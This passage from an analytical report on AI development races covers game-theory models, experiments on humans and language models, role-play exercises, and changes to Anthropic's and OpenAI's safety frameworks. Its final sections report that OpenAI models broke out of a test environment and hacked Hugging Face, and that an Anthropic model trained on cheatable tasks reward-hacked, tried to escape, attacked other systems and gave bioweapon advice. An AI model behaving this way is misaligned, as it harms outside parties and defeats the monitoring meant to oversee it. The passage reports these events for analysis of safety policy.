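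The calibration also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. The same danger is then concentrated in less time, so finishing quickly avoids more of it, and the assumed pace isn't a stable choice at any strength of contest. The median forecasts that Gan cites for this period range from 9 to 18 months, so this could easily happen. When Gan keeps the contest at its original strength, developers racing through a 9- or 12-month takeoff put the maximum of 95 percent into research. Removing the contest first still closes more than 90 percent of the gap, so the calibration's failure here doesn't mean the prize no longer matters.

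Two further failures occur when delay adds too little safety. The first occurs when more than about 79 percent of the hazard comes from models in use rather than from training new ones. The second occurs when a 12-month pause for safety research would still leave the probability of catastrophe above about 49 percent.

The 5.8 percent also depends on an extreme policy. For almost six years, developers would put less than a thousandth of their computing power into capability research, even though that power doubles every six months. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most a year, the best common pace would still leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

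### Fewer developers, open findings or one careful developer

In Gan's baseline, the risk is 75 percent with three developers, 53 percent with two, and 81 percent with four or five. Fewer rivals are safer here, but two developers still race. Removing one of the three reduces the risk less than a third as much as a common rule for all three would.

Gan reaches conclusions about the number of developers similar to those of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but from different assumptions. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms, while in Gan's model each new developer brings its own computing power. The baseline assumes that the industry's total hazard at any given pace is the same however many developers there are. If each new developer adds its own hazard instead, individual developers may slow down as others join, but total risk still rises from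 one developer to five in the calibrated cases.

Open publication works much better in theory. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, so there would be no reward for speed. Each developer's research would also advance everyone's models, and Gan shows that each developer would then take into account all of the hazard its research added. The developers would slow to the same pace as under the common rule, without anyone setting a limit.

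Real publication falls well short of this, because a delay of a few months gives the publisher a head start and companies keep some findings private. The model also doesn't account for foreign rivals, who can read the findings too. And it covers only the danger of misalignment, not the harm that malicious people could do with published methods.

One developer slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule that binds all three. If one developer slows to the pace the rule would set, its rivals reduce their research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve. A milder limit followed by only one developer achieves a similar fraction of the reduction it would achieve if all three followed it.

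The article from the Harris School of Public Policy is more optimistic. It predicts that rivals will slow down when a firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, how rivals respond to a small step towards caution depends on the size of the prize compared with the rest of the business. They slow down if the prize is large enough and speed up if it is smaller. The model's baseline is exactly on the boundary, so rivals don't react to a small step.

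Gan applies these results to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which six companies accepted safety audits but no limit on speed. In the model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each developer still gains as much from speeding up as before. If the audits led every developer to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, developers would also raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent by taking computing power from customers. The risk would fall only to 53.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent under the same safety share and a common rule on pace.

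So the accord could still reduce risk considerably, even in a model that is pessimistic about it. Gan doesn't model the audits, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a company postponed a release because an auditor found a serious fault.

### When a rule costs more than it gains

Regulation can also be unnecessary or harmful. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers that compete in pairs and tend to copy whatever has worked best. Safe developers spend money and time on precautions. Unsafe developers skip them and work faster, but risk a disaster that wipes out their gains.

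In a simple example that ignores the smaller costs and income along the way, the prize is 100 and unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. Two safe developers share the prize and get 50 each. Two unsafe developers also get 50 each, but they finish in two thirds of the time, so they earn at a rate equivalent to 75 each. An unsafe developer competing with a safe one takes the whole prize, which is equivalent to 150 at its faster pace, and the safe one gets nothing.

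Let p be the probability of disaster for an unsafe developer. Developers do better if everyone is safe than if everyone is unsafe when

50 > 75(1 − p), or p > 0.33.

But safe behaviour has to compete with unsafe behaviour before everyone adopts it. If a developer is equally likely to meet either kind, safety pays better only when

50 + 0 > (150 + 75)(1 − p), or p > 0.78.

When the risk of disaster is between 0.33 and 0.78, developers come to work unsafely even though they would all be better off working safely, so regulation helps. Above 0.78, fear of disaster already keeps most of them careful. Below 0.33, enforcing safety would make developers worse off, because they would lose more by going slowly than they would gain by avoiding disasters.

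If the prize is very far away, developers depend more on income from their current products. Most then work safely without a new rule, and Han and colleagues find that less monitoring can even improve welfare when disasters are unlikely. With more than two competitors, regulation is needed under a wider range of conditions, because a bigger group is more likely to include at least one reckless developer, and that developer wins the race.

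These results are a poor guide to catastrophes, because "welfare" here means the developers' own average gains. Han and colleagues also try spreading the losses among all the competitors, which doesn't change the boundaries in a short race, but even then nobody outside the race loses anything. A company might sensibly accept a 30 percent chance that its own product fails, but a 30 percent chance of killing bystanders would call for regulation at any speed. The model does show that the existence of a race isn't enough to justify a rule.

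In this model, any developer can end up competing with any other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) instead gave a few developers many more competitors than the rest. Unsafe behaviour became less common under almost all conditions, and they suggest that regulators could influence the whole field by focusing on a minority of developers. But their simulations had between 100 and about 1,000 players, so the results apply better to a broad technology industry than to a handful of frontier developers.

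### What two firms would agree to

Firms might choose to race even if they trusted each other completely. Fudenberg and Koh's model has three ranges of risk, which show when such firms would race and therefore which part of the danger comes from rivalry.

In one of their examples, each unit of progress raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 2 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 1. A firm can make at most one unit of progress per period, and safety research advances half as fast. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety research, each makes an extra half unit of progress per period. This adds 1 to the growth of its own profits, but its rival's extra progress subtracts 0.5, for a net gain of 0.5. If the rate of disaster is below 0.5, both firms prefer to race, so neither would want a pact to slow down.

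A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up the full 1, so it will slow down alone only if the rate of disaster is above 1. Between 0.5 and 1, both firms would rather slow down together, but neither wants to do it alone. Rivalry causes the danger in this range. Below 0.5, the firms race because they count only their own profits and would lose less from a disaster than from delay. Letting them coordinate would not slow them down, but making them pay for harm to the public could, because they would then lose more in a disaster.

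Pacing is also difficult for the leader. In the version Fudenberg and Koh study, the leader slows or pauses until the other firm catches up, and then the two advance together as safety research allows. If safety research has fallen too far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing, because waiting would mean losing growth for a long time with dangerous models already in use. An agreement is therefore easier to reach early. Faster safety research also makes pacing easier to sustain, but both firms could still get stuck racing.

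Secrecy can undermine joint restraint when the disaster risk is in the middle range, but it matters less outside that range. If the risk is high enough, the firms can sustain restraint even when each sees the other's progress late. If it is low enough, openness doesn't help, because both want to race anyway. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could reveal their progress sooner by letting an outside evaluator, such as METR, which tests frontier models, track their unreleased models. The evaluator would reveal how far a firm had got without publishing its methods, so it would help foreign rivals less than the open publication in Gan's model.

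### Why the models give different advice

| Model | Safety effort | Who bears a disaster | What rivals can see and do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Firms choose it, at the expense of speed | All firms | Firms choose once and can't react |
| Gan | Fixed share of computing power | All developers | Each keeps a constant pace and can't react |
| Han and colleagues | All or nothing | The unsafe developer, or all competitors in an extension | Some developers copy the rival's last move |
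| Fudenberg and Koh | Safety research advances at a fixed rate | Both firms | Each sees the other's progress, at once or after a delay, and can react |

Gan treats safety effort as fixed, so a developer can become safer only by slowing down, which helps explain why Gan finds limits on speed so powerful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues let firms choose their safety effort, and find that extra resources can make firms safer in industries with few firms. Real developers probably fall between these two assumptions. They can move computing power to safety research quickly, but some safety problems take time to solve however much they spend.

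If a reckless developer alone bears the loss from a disaster, a high enough risk will make it careful. If others share the loss, fear of disaster has less effect on its decision, or none, as in Tan's model.

In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to limit development speed fails because each developer gains by breaking it and the others can't punish it later. Real developers can punish cheating, as can the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so Gan may be too pessimistic about voluntary restraint, provided that rivals would notice cheating in time. Gan acknowledges that allowing developers to respond could change the results.

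### Reducing the number of rivals in practice

All of these models leave out much of what makes mergers controversial. A smaller industry might race less but still give a few companies too much power over prices and politics. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant companies could absorb their rivals after a crash unless regulators act first.

A shared rule avoids some of these drawbacks because it slows the competitors without merging them. But companies that agree on a pace among themselves may break competition law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the AI industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Gan would treat agreements on research pace and safety differently from agreements on prices or output, but concedes that the model doesn't prove an exemption would be harmless. If the government set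 the limit, the companies would not need to negotiate one.

Foreign competitors are harder to deal with. *Should there be just one western AGI project* argues that merging Western projects would reduce racing between them, and that a single project might be easier to protect from theft. The effect on the race with China is unclear, because the United States might speed up or slow down, and China might speed up in response. The essay also raises the possibility that competition sometimes pushes companies to outdo each other on safety, a benefit that a merger would remove.

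## Do people placed in such a race behave as the models predict?

The models of races assume that competitors weigh every payoff correctly, but real people may not. In one of the few direct tests, people playing a simplified race took the unsafe option more than half the time, even in a group where a player who won using only unsafe moves had a 90 percent chance of losing everything. But they did not respond to the size of the risk as theory predicted.

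For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The main analysis covers 338 people. Most of those who dropped out ran out of time or failed a quiz on the rules.

### How the race worked

Each player represented a company competing with one other company for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between a Safe move, which took their company forward by 1 step, and an Unsafe move, which took it forward by 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so players could not plan for a known ending.

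Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. In each round, players also earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6.

Only the winner of a race risked a "setback", which wiped out everything they had earned in it. The risk rose with the winner's share of Unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60 percent group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

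The table uses Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas to give a player's expected earnings, in units, if each side sticks to one move throughout a race of average length (nine rounds).

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

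At 10 percent, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 percent, each side does best by matching the other, as in the RAND model with a high shared cost.

Real players can change their moves during the race, so they can easily exploit a rival who always plays Safe. A single Unsafe move is enough to beat that rival by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that move carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback and raises the player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99.

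Fernández Domingos and Han therefore built a model that also includes players who copy their rival's last move. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the model and calculated its predictions. At the model's main settings, players choose Unsafe 99 percent of the time when the maximum risk is 10 percent, 98 percent of the time when it is 60 percent, and 2 percent of the time when it is 90 percent. After the first round, the real players chose Unsafe 64, 56 and 56 percent of the time at those three risk levels.

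The model fits better with much more noise, so that successful strategies spread only slightly faster than unsuccessful ones. But Fernández Domingos and Han chose the model's strategies after seeing how people played, and tuned the noise to the same data, so the better fit is weak evidence that the model describes how people think.

### The predictions that failed

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their hypotheses. They expected players to act more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected players' general attitudes to risk to predict how often they chose Unsafe.

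The data supported neither hypothesis. The 60 and 90 percent groups behaved almost identically. Before the race, the researchers had measured attitudes to risk by asking each player to pick one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. These choices did not predict the players' moves in the race.

The researchers added the 10 percent group later, because their revised model predicted a clearer difference at low risk. This group did choose Unsafe somewhat more often, and the difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison. But its members played after the others had finished, and more than two thirds of them were South African, compared with about a third of the other two groups combined. In the main analysis, which adjusts for nationality, age and sex, the difference is not significant.

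### What the players seemed to respond to

The clearest of the other patterns Fernández Domingos and Han found concerned the rival's last move. When a player had just chosen Safe in a race that was about level, the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe as if the rival had chosen Safe (the coefficient is 0.607, and e^0.607 ≈ 1.83). For a player who would otherwise be equally likely to choose either move, this raises the chance of Unsafe from 50 to about 65 percent.

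Experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma often find similar copying. One player's restraint also makes the other's more likely, which is encouraging for agreements that rely on such matching, like the one in the RAND model.

Exploratory findings like this one carry less weight than a successful prediction. Researchers who search their data after the fact can examine many patterns, and about one in 20 will pass the usual test of significance by luck even if none is real. The finding about the rival's move is unlikely to be pure luck, since its p-value is 0.002 and the effect appears in every version of the main analysis. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.)

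The size of the effect is less certain. The researchers had also registered a different statistical method, which allows for some pairs being generally more reckless than others. With that method, the odds are only about 1.3 times as high (p = 0.057). The data also cannot show that one move caused the next, because the rival was also reacting to the player's earlier moves.

The experiment gives only faint support to the idea that falling behind makes people reckless, less than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both sides played Safe, each extra step a player was behind multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.3. The p-value is 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05, and it rises to 0.113 if the analysis leaves out each player's first move. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more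 likely to choose Unsafe again. One possible reason is that Unsafe moves put players ahead, so habitual risk-takers tend to be in the lead.

### What the design leaves out

Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how many of the Unsafe moves were due to competition. Measuring that would require a comparison group of people developing the technology alone. Unsafe moves also paid more in each round, so even a player who cared little about winning had some reason to choose them.

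Unlike a catastrophe, the setback could affect only the winner, so the loser was safe from it. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent and the rival always plays Unsafe. A player who does the same will tie and can expect about 7 units. A player who starts with one Safe move and then copies the rival will finish half a step behind and keep about 17 units at no risk.

A company that lost the race to build a catastrophic AI system would still be harmed by the catastrophe. In Tan's model, the loss therefore cancels out of the company's decision. A shared risk should thus restrain selfish players less than the private risk in this experiment did. But some people who would gamble with their own £2 might be more careful when others could be harmed. The experiment doesn't test which effect is stronger.

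The players were also not executives or officials. They were in their late twenties on average, and they played an anonymous stranger for a small prize. A chief executive has a reputation and legal duties, and can negotiate with rivals or ask for regulation. These differences might make an executive more cautious than the players, but a prize worth billions might make one less cautious.

### Language models in the same race

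In August 2026, Pham and colleagues published results from seven language models playing the same game. The team includes both researchers from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

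Individual people ranged from almost always choosing Safe to almost always choosing Unsafe, while most of the models stayed within a narrow range. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into 11 common patterns. People produced all 11, but every Claude Opus 5 sequence fit one of just two. Some of this contrast is expected, because running one model 60 times is more like testing one person 60 times than testing 60 people.

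The rival's last move was the best predictor of people's next choice, but among the AI models this was clearly true only of Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Opus 5 almost always played Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never did when it was 90 percent. The Gemini models also became more careful as the risk rose. In their response to risk, Claude Opus 5 and the Gemini models were closer to the theory than the people were.

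Instructions had an even larger effect. Pham and colleagues gave some models one of six descriptions of the company's executive, ranging from very cautious to very bold. Switching from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe moves by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a company let such a system make its decisions, those decisions would depend heavily on what people told it to do. Experiments on delegating dishonest acts to AI give more direct evidence of what people would ask for.

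It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran their main comprehension test on only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of those that required updating the state of the race after a move. In another test, they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Swapping the letters' meanings changed how the model played, although the game was the same.

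### Role-play exercises

Role-play exercises include much of what the experiment leaves out, such as governments, treaties, spies and players who know the subject. In Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began developing in the late 2010s, players usually act as the US and Chinese governments and a large technology company from each country. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what three facilitators learned from running 43 games between 2020 and 2024.

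A typical game has eight to 12 players in four teams, and each turn represents two years. All teams commit to their plans before learning what the others have chosen. Each team divides its research effort among different technologies, including safety, and takes up to two other actions, which can be anything from proposing a treaty to launching a cyberattack. Teams can keep their choices secret.

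A facilitator then decides what happens, using dice, personal judgement and scores for each team's political, military and cyber power. The most advanced AI in the game would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, a dice roll usually determines whether it is safe.

Companies in these games often race when they can see each other's research, and teams often steal secrets from one another. Companies talk a lot about safety, but near the end they often neglect it or try to get governments to pay for it. In quite a few games, the side that is behind attacks the leader to stop it from finishing. In a few, the parties agree to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. The facilitator may then ask each party privately whether it will comply, and usually at least one cheats.

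No team delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. Many players knew about the danger, and in at least 25 games more than half of them worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Some groups paused development at an earlier stage, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that those games often went better. They found that the best outcomes came from recognising the problem early, building trust over years and agreeing on ways to check compliance. Fudenberg and Koh likewise found that early agreement and openness can help.

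But these games illustrate how a race might go more than they measure how likely that outcome is. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided what happened in it and co-wrote the paper. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and they mostly describe events as common or rare without counting them. They also did not run a version without a race for comparison.

The rules also encourage some of the behaviour. They set conditions for victory, and the designers deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality. A team that holds back on the last turn has no later turn in which to benefit, which may help explain why nobody delayed. Most players came from Europe and North America, so when they played Chinese leaders as at least as careful about safety as American ones, they showed how they imagine those leaders, who may act differently.

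Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, published in September 2025, describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The US team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator, Gruetzemacher, announced that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. On a later turn, with human-level AI in reach, no team put any resources into safety research. One team eventually deployed a system without being sure it was safe, and it wiped out humanity. Gruetzemacher wanted players to leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". As Time points out, the game's rules are based on the assumption that very powerful AI will arrive soon and will probably be dangerous.

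Serving officials have tried similar exercises. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told Time that from 2022 officials from several departments met in the White House Situation Room to plan for AGI. They played both the American and Chinese sides and tried to anticipate each country's moves. The details might show more about how governments would behave, but they remain classified.

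## Have competition and cost led AI companies to weaken their safeguards?

The conduct of real companies is better evidence than experiments and role-play games, but it is harder to interpret because we cannot observe what a company would have decided without rivals. The clearest case is from February 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its commitment to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. It gave the likely behaviour of other developers as a main reason, and kept the protections it already had. There is less evidence that competition has weakened safeguards already in use, and both Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have sometimes slowed their own work to their own disadvantage.

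### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. It was the first company to publish such a framework. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have also drawn on these frameworks.

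In its original policy, Anthropic promised that if a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would not go further without stricter safeguards. If it couldn't put them in place in time, it promised to pause development and deployment.

In 2023, an escape clause in a footnote covered only an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. Anthropic widened the clause in the second version, of October 2024. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection, though it would also press the US government to regulate. The promise to pause therefore already depended on what rivals did. But Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave the impression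 that the promise was binding and failed to correct people who took it that way.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) makes the dependence on rivals much more prominent. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. These are three of the four capability thresholds, in shortened form:

| What AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
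|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its current protections or better ones | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams to make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Extend its current protections to more uses, and advise governments on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-funded teams, probably with security strong enough to stop most states from stealing the model |
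| Greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Log and analyse its own AI development, research stronger security, and publish risk reports with outside review | Make a strong argument that neither state-backed users nor malicious employees gain much ability to cause a catastrophe, and that the AI itself is unlikely to cause one |

In its old policy, Anthropic presented some of the measures in the right-hand column as its own commitments. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not match them. They say it now starts from weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them only if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

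### The company's reasons

Anthropic's central argument is that one careful company may not make the world safer. If Anthropic paused to work on safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but seems likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic was therefore responding to a race it expected rather than to a particular rival's release.

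In the post announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that have less to do with rivals. Its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing doesn't show that the risk is high either, and laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but American politics had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth.

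The remaining reason was that a single company might not be able to provide the strongest safeguards. A RAND report on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, found that stopping top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Stopping them would probably require help from national security agencies.

That difficulty would exist even if Anthropic had no competitors. But it explains only why the company might lack the safeguards, not why it would keep building more powerful models without them, since pausing requires no new technology. Anthropic relies on its argument about rivals to justify continuing, although a sceptic could point to the revenue it would lose by pausing.

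The timing of the change is suggestive but not conclusive. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain how it had dealt with the risk that the model was pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, the new policy removed the threshold, kept only a higher one, and turned the required explanation into a recommendation for the industry.

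Anthropic made a similar but smaller change in May 2025, when it narrowed the security part of a stricter set of protections before activating them. The security requirements had already excluded attacks by the most skilled insiders working for a state, and the change excluded attacks by all other sophisticated insiders too. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees capable of stealing one hardly affected the risk.

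In both cases the company relaxed a requirement shortly before it would, or might, have had to meet it. Worry about rivals or a wish to save money could explain the timing. But the company could also have written its rules years in advance and found, when it came to apply them, that some made little sense.

A company that races reluctantly should welcome a rule that also binds its competitors. In its new policy, Anthropic suggests that outside bodies should decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether the arguments are good enough. But Williams and Freund thought in March 2026 that Anthropic's lobbying for regulation fell short of what its own argument required. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed federal legislation.

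### A mixed verdict

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. They still think dropping the promise makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps drawn in regulators. Pausing to keep it would have been a credible warning that might have led other companies or governments to act. A report that describes the risk as unacceptable but explains why the company is going ahead would have much less effect.

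They also worry that companies which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will now weaken them without adding anything in return. They think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a requirement that its board approve the release of any model above a certain capability.

Williams and Freund reach a more favourable judgment because they prefer an honest policy to a strict one that the company wouldn't follow. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but the two had always thought this unlikely. It could also have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, but that would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one triggered expensive measures or a pause.

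Their argument is persuasive if Anthropic would never have paused, but it makes the competitive explanation reflect worse on the industry, because it implies that even an explicit public promise by a company founded to make AI safer would not have held back its development.

In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report covering its public models and some internal ones. If it goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar dangers anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and explain how that affected its decision. The board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the report. These reports could provide unusually direct evidence about how competition affects safety decisions. But Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and mostly decides what to leave out. The policy requires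 an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that matters to the overall risk.

### Promises that depend on competitors

An appendix to the policy lists what Anthropic will do in certain competitive situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | It will delay as long as needed to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, unless it loses its lead |
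| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | It will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay |

The first promise fits the older model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader can be more careful when its lead is larger. The second resembles the strategies that keep both sides cautious in the RAND model of repeated races, where each side is careful as long as the other is.

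However, the appendix contains no promise to delay when the race is close and at least one competitor is careless. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the least caution in this situation, which may be the usual one. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a November 2026 passage in which Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A single careless competitor also releases Anthropic from its promise to match careful ones. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

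Anthropic revised its scaling policy four times between April and July. The appendix in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now states that the company would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in situations the table doesn't cover. Anthropic regards this as a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. The company would still decide at the time whether to do so.

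The later revisions strengthened some checks and weakened others. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now ask for an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. But Anthropic no longer has to show the complete report to all staff with regular clearance, only to at least 200 employees. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. Its staff had been one of the policy's safeguards, because they could object if the public version left out something important.

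### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI has a comparable policy, the *Preparedness Framework*. Under the April 2025 version, a model that reaches "High" capability in an area such as biology or hacking needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" capability also needs them during development. If OpenAI rigorously confirms that another developer has created such a system without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements in that area. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change publicly, the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, with evidence to support this.

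Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a shorter version of this clause that left out its conditions. The full text is more careful, and its reasoning makes sense up to a point. If anyone can already get help with a dangerous task from a rival's model, blocking the same help in ChatGPT prevents less harm than before.

But the same reasoning could lower standards across an industry. Suppose every developer had such a clause, and three developers' safeguards rated 9, 8 and 3 on an invented scale. Once the third released its system, the other two could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the third. Each could argue that its cut added little risk because the dangerous help was already available elsewhere. Criminals would then have three poorly guarded systems to choose from instead of one. OpenAI's first condition should prevent this if the company applies it strictly, but OpenAI itself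 decides whether it has been met.

Anthropic's escape clause of October 2024 had been based on much the same idea. Both clauses are evidence that the companies expected competition to put pressure on their safeguards, but permission to lower standards doesn't show that either company has lowered them.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its safety framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. In August 2026 it found early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level in hacking. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new version of the framework was under way. When OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, it still referred readers to the framework announced in April 2025. OpenAI had tightened its safeguards by then, so its written rules lagged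 behind its practice.

Other reports about OpenAI are harder to assess. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports in 2025 that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Pressure to release models could explain this, but so could the automated tests that OpenAI was introducing. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists.

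### What safety costs

Developers use the same limited supply of chips to train models, serve customers and check that models behave as they should. Gan's model treats the share of chips for safety research as fixed, but real companies have to choose it, and every increase leaves less for products and other research.

OpenAI has published a rare estimate of one part of this safety tax. In July 2026 several of its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then introduced a system that monitors models as they work, looking for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models, or about 200 extra chips for every 1,000 those models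 use.

Before the breach, OpenAI had focused on the activities it considered most dangerous and had not monitored every training run in which models could use tools. OpenAI doesn't give a reason for this gap. It may have been cost, or the company may simply have misjudged which activities were most dangerous.

Safety measures also take up staff time. From April 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. The company did this partly out of self-interest, because its latest model had become valuable enough to attract well-funded thieves.

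In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) noted that a company that slows down too much risks losing customers to a competitor with a more capable model.

Costs like these give a company a motive to economise on safety, but they don't show that any company has done so. Anthropic's account of how it trains its models provides more direct evidence.

### When training outpaced the checks

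In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from automatic scores. A badly designed task can teach it to cheat, for example by fooling the program that scores its work. This is called reward hacking. Anthropic uses software to look for faulty tasks, and staff examine the ones it flags.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by spring 2026 the company was producing training environments, the settings in which models attempt such tasks, "faster than our systems could vet them". In April it stopped all changes to the environments for about a month and rebuilt the process. It found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments. Even afterwards, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

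To test how much this matters, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments with known opportunities to cheat. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other companies' systems. It also gave advice on making biological weapons when it predicted this would score well with the program grading its answers. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much.

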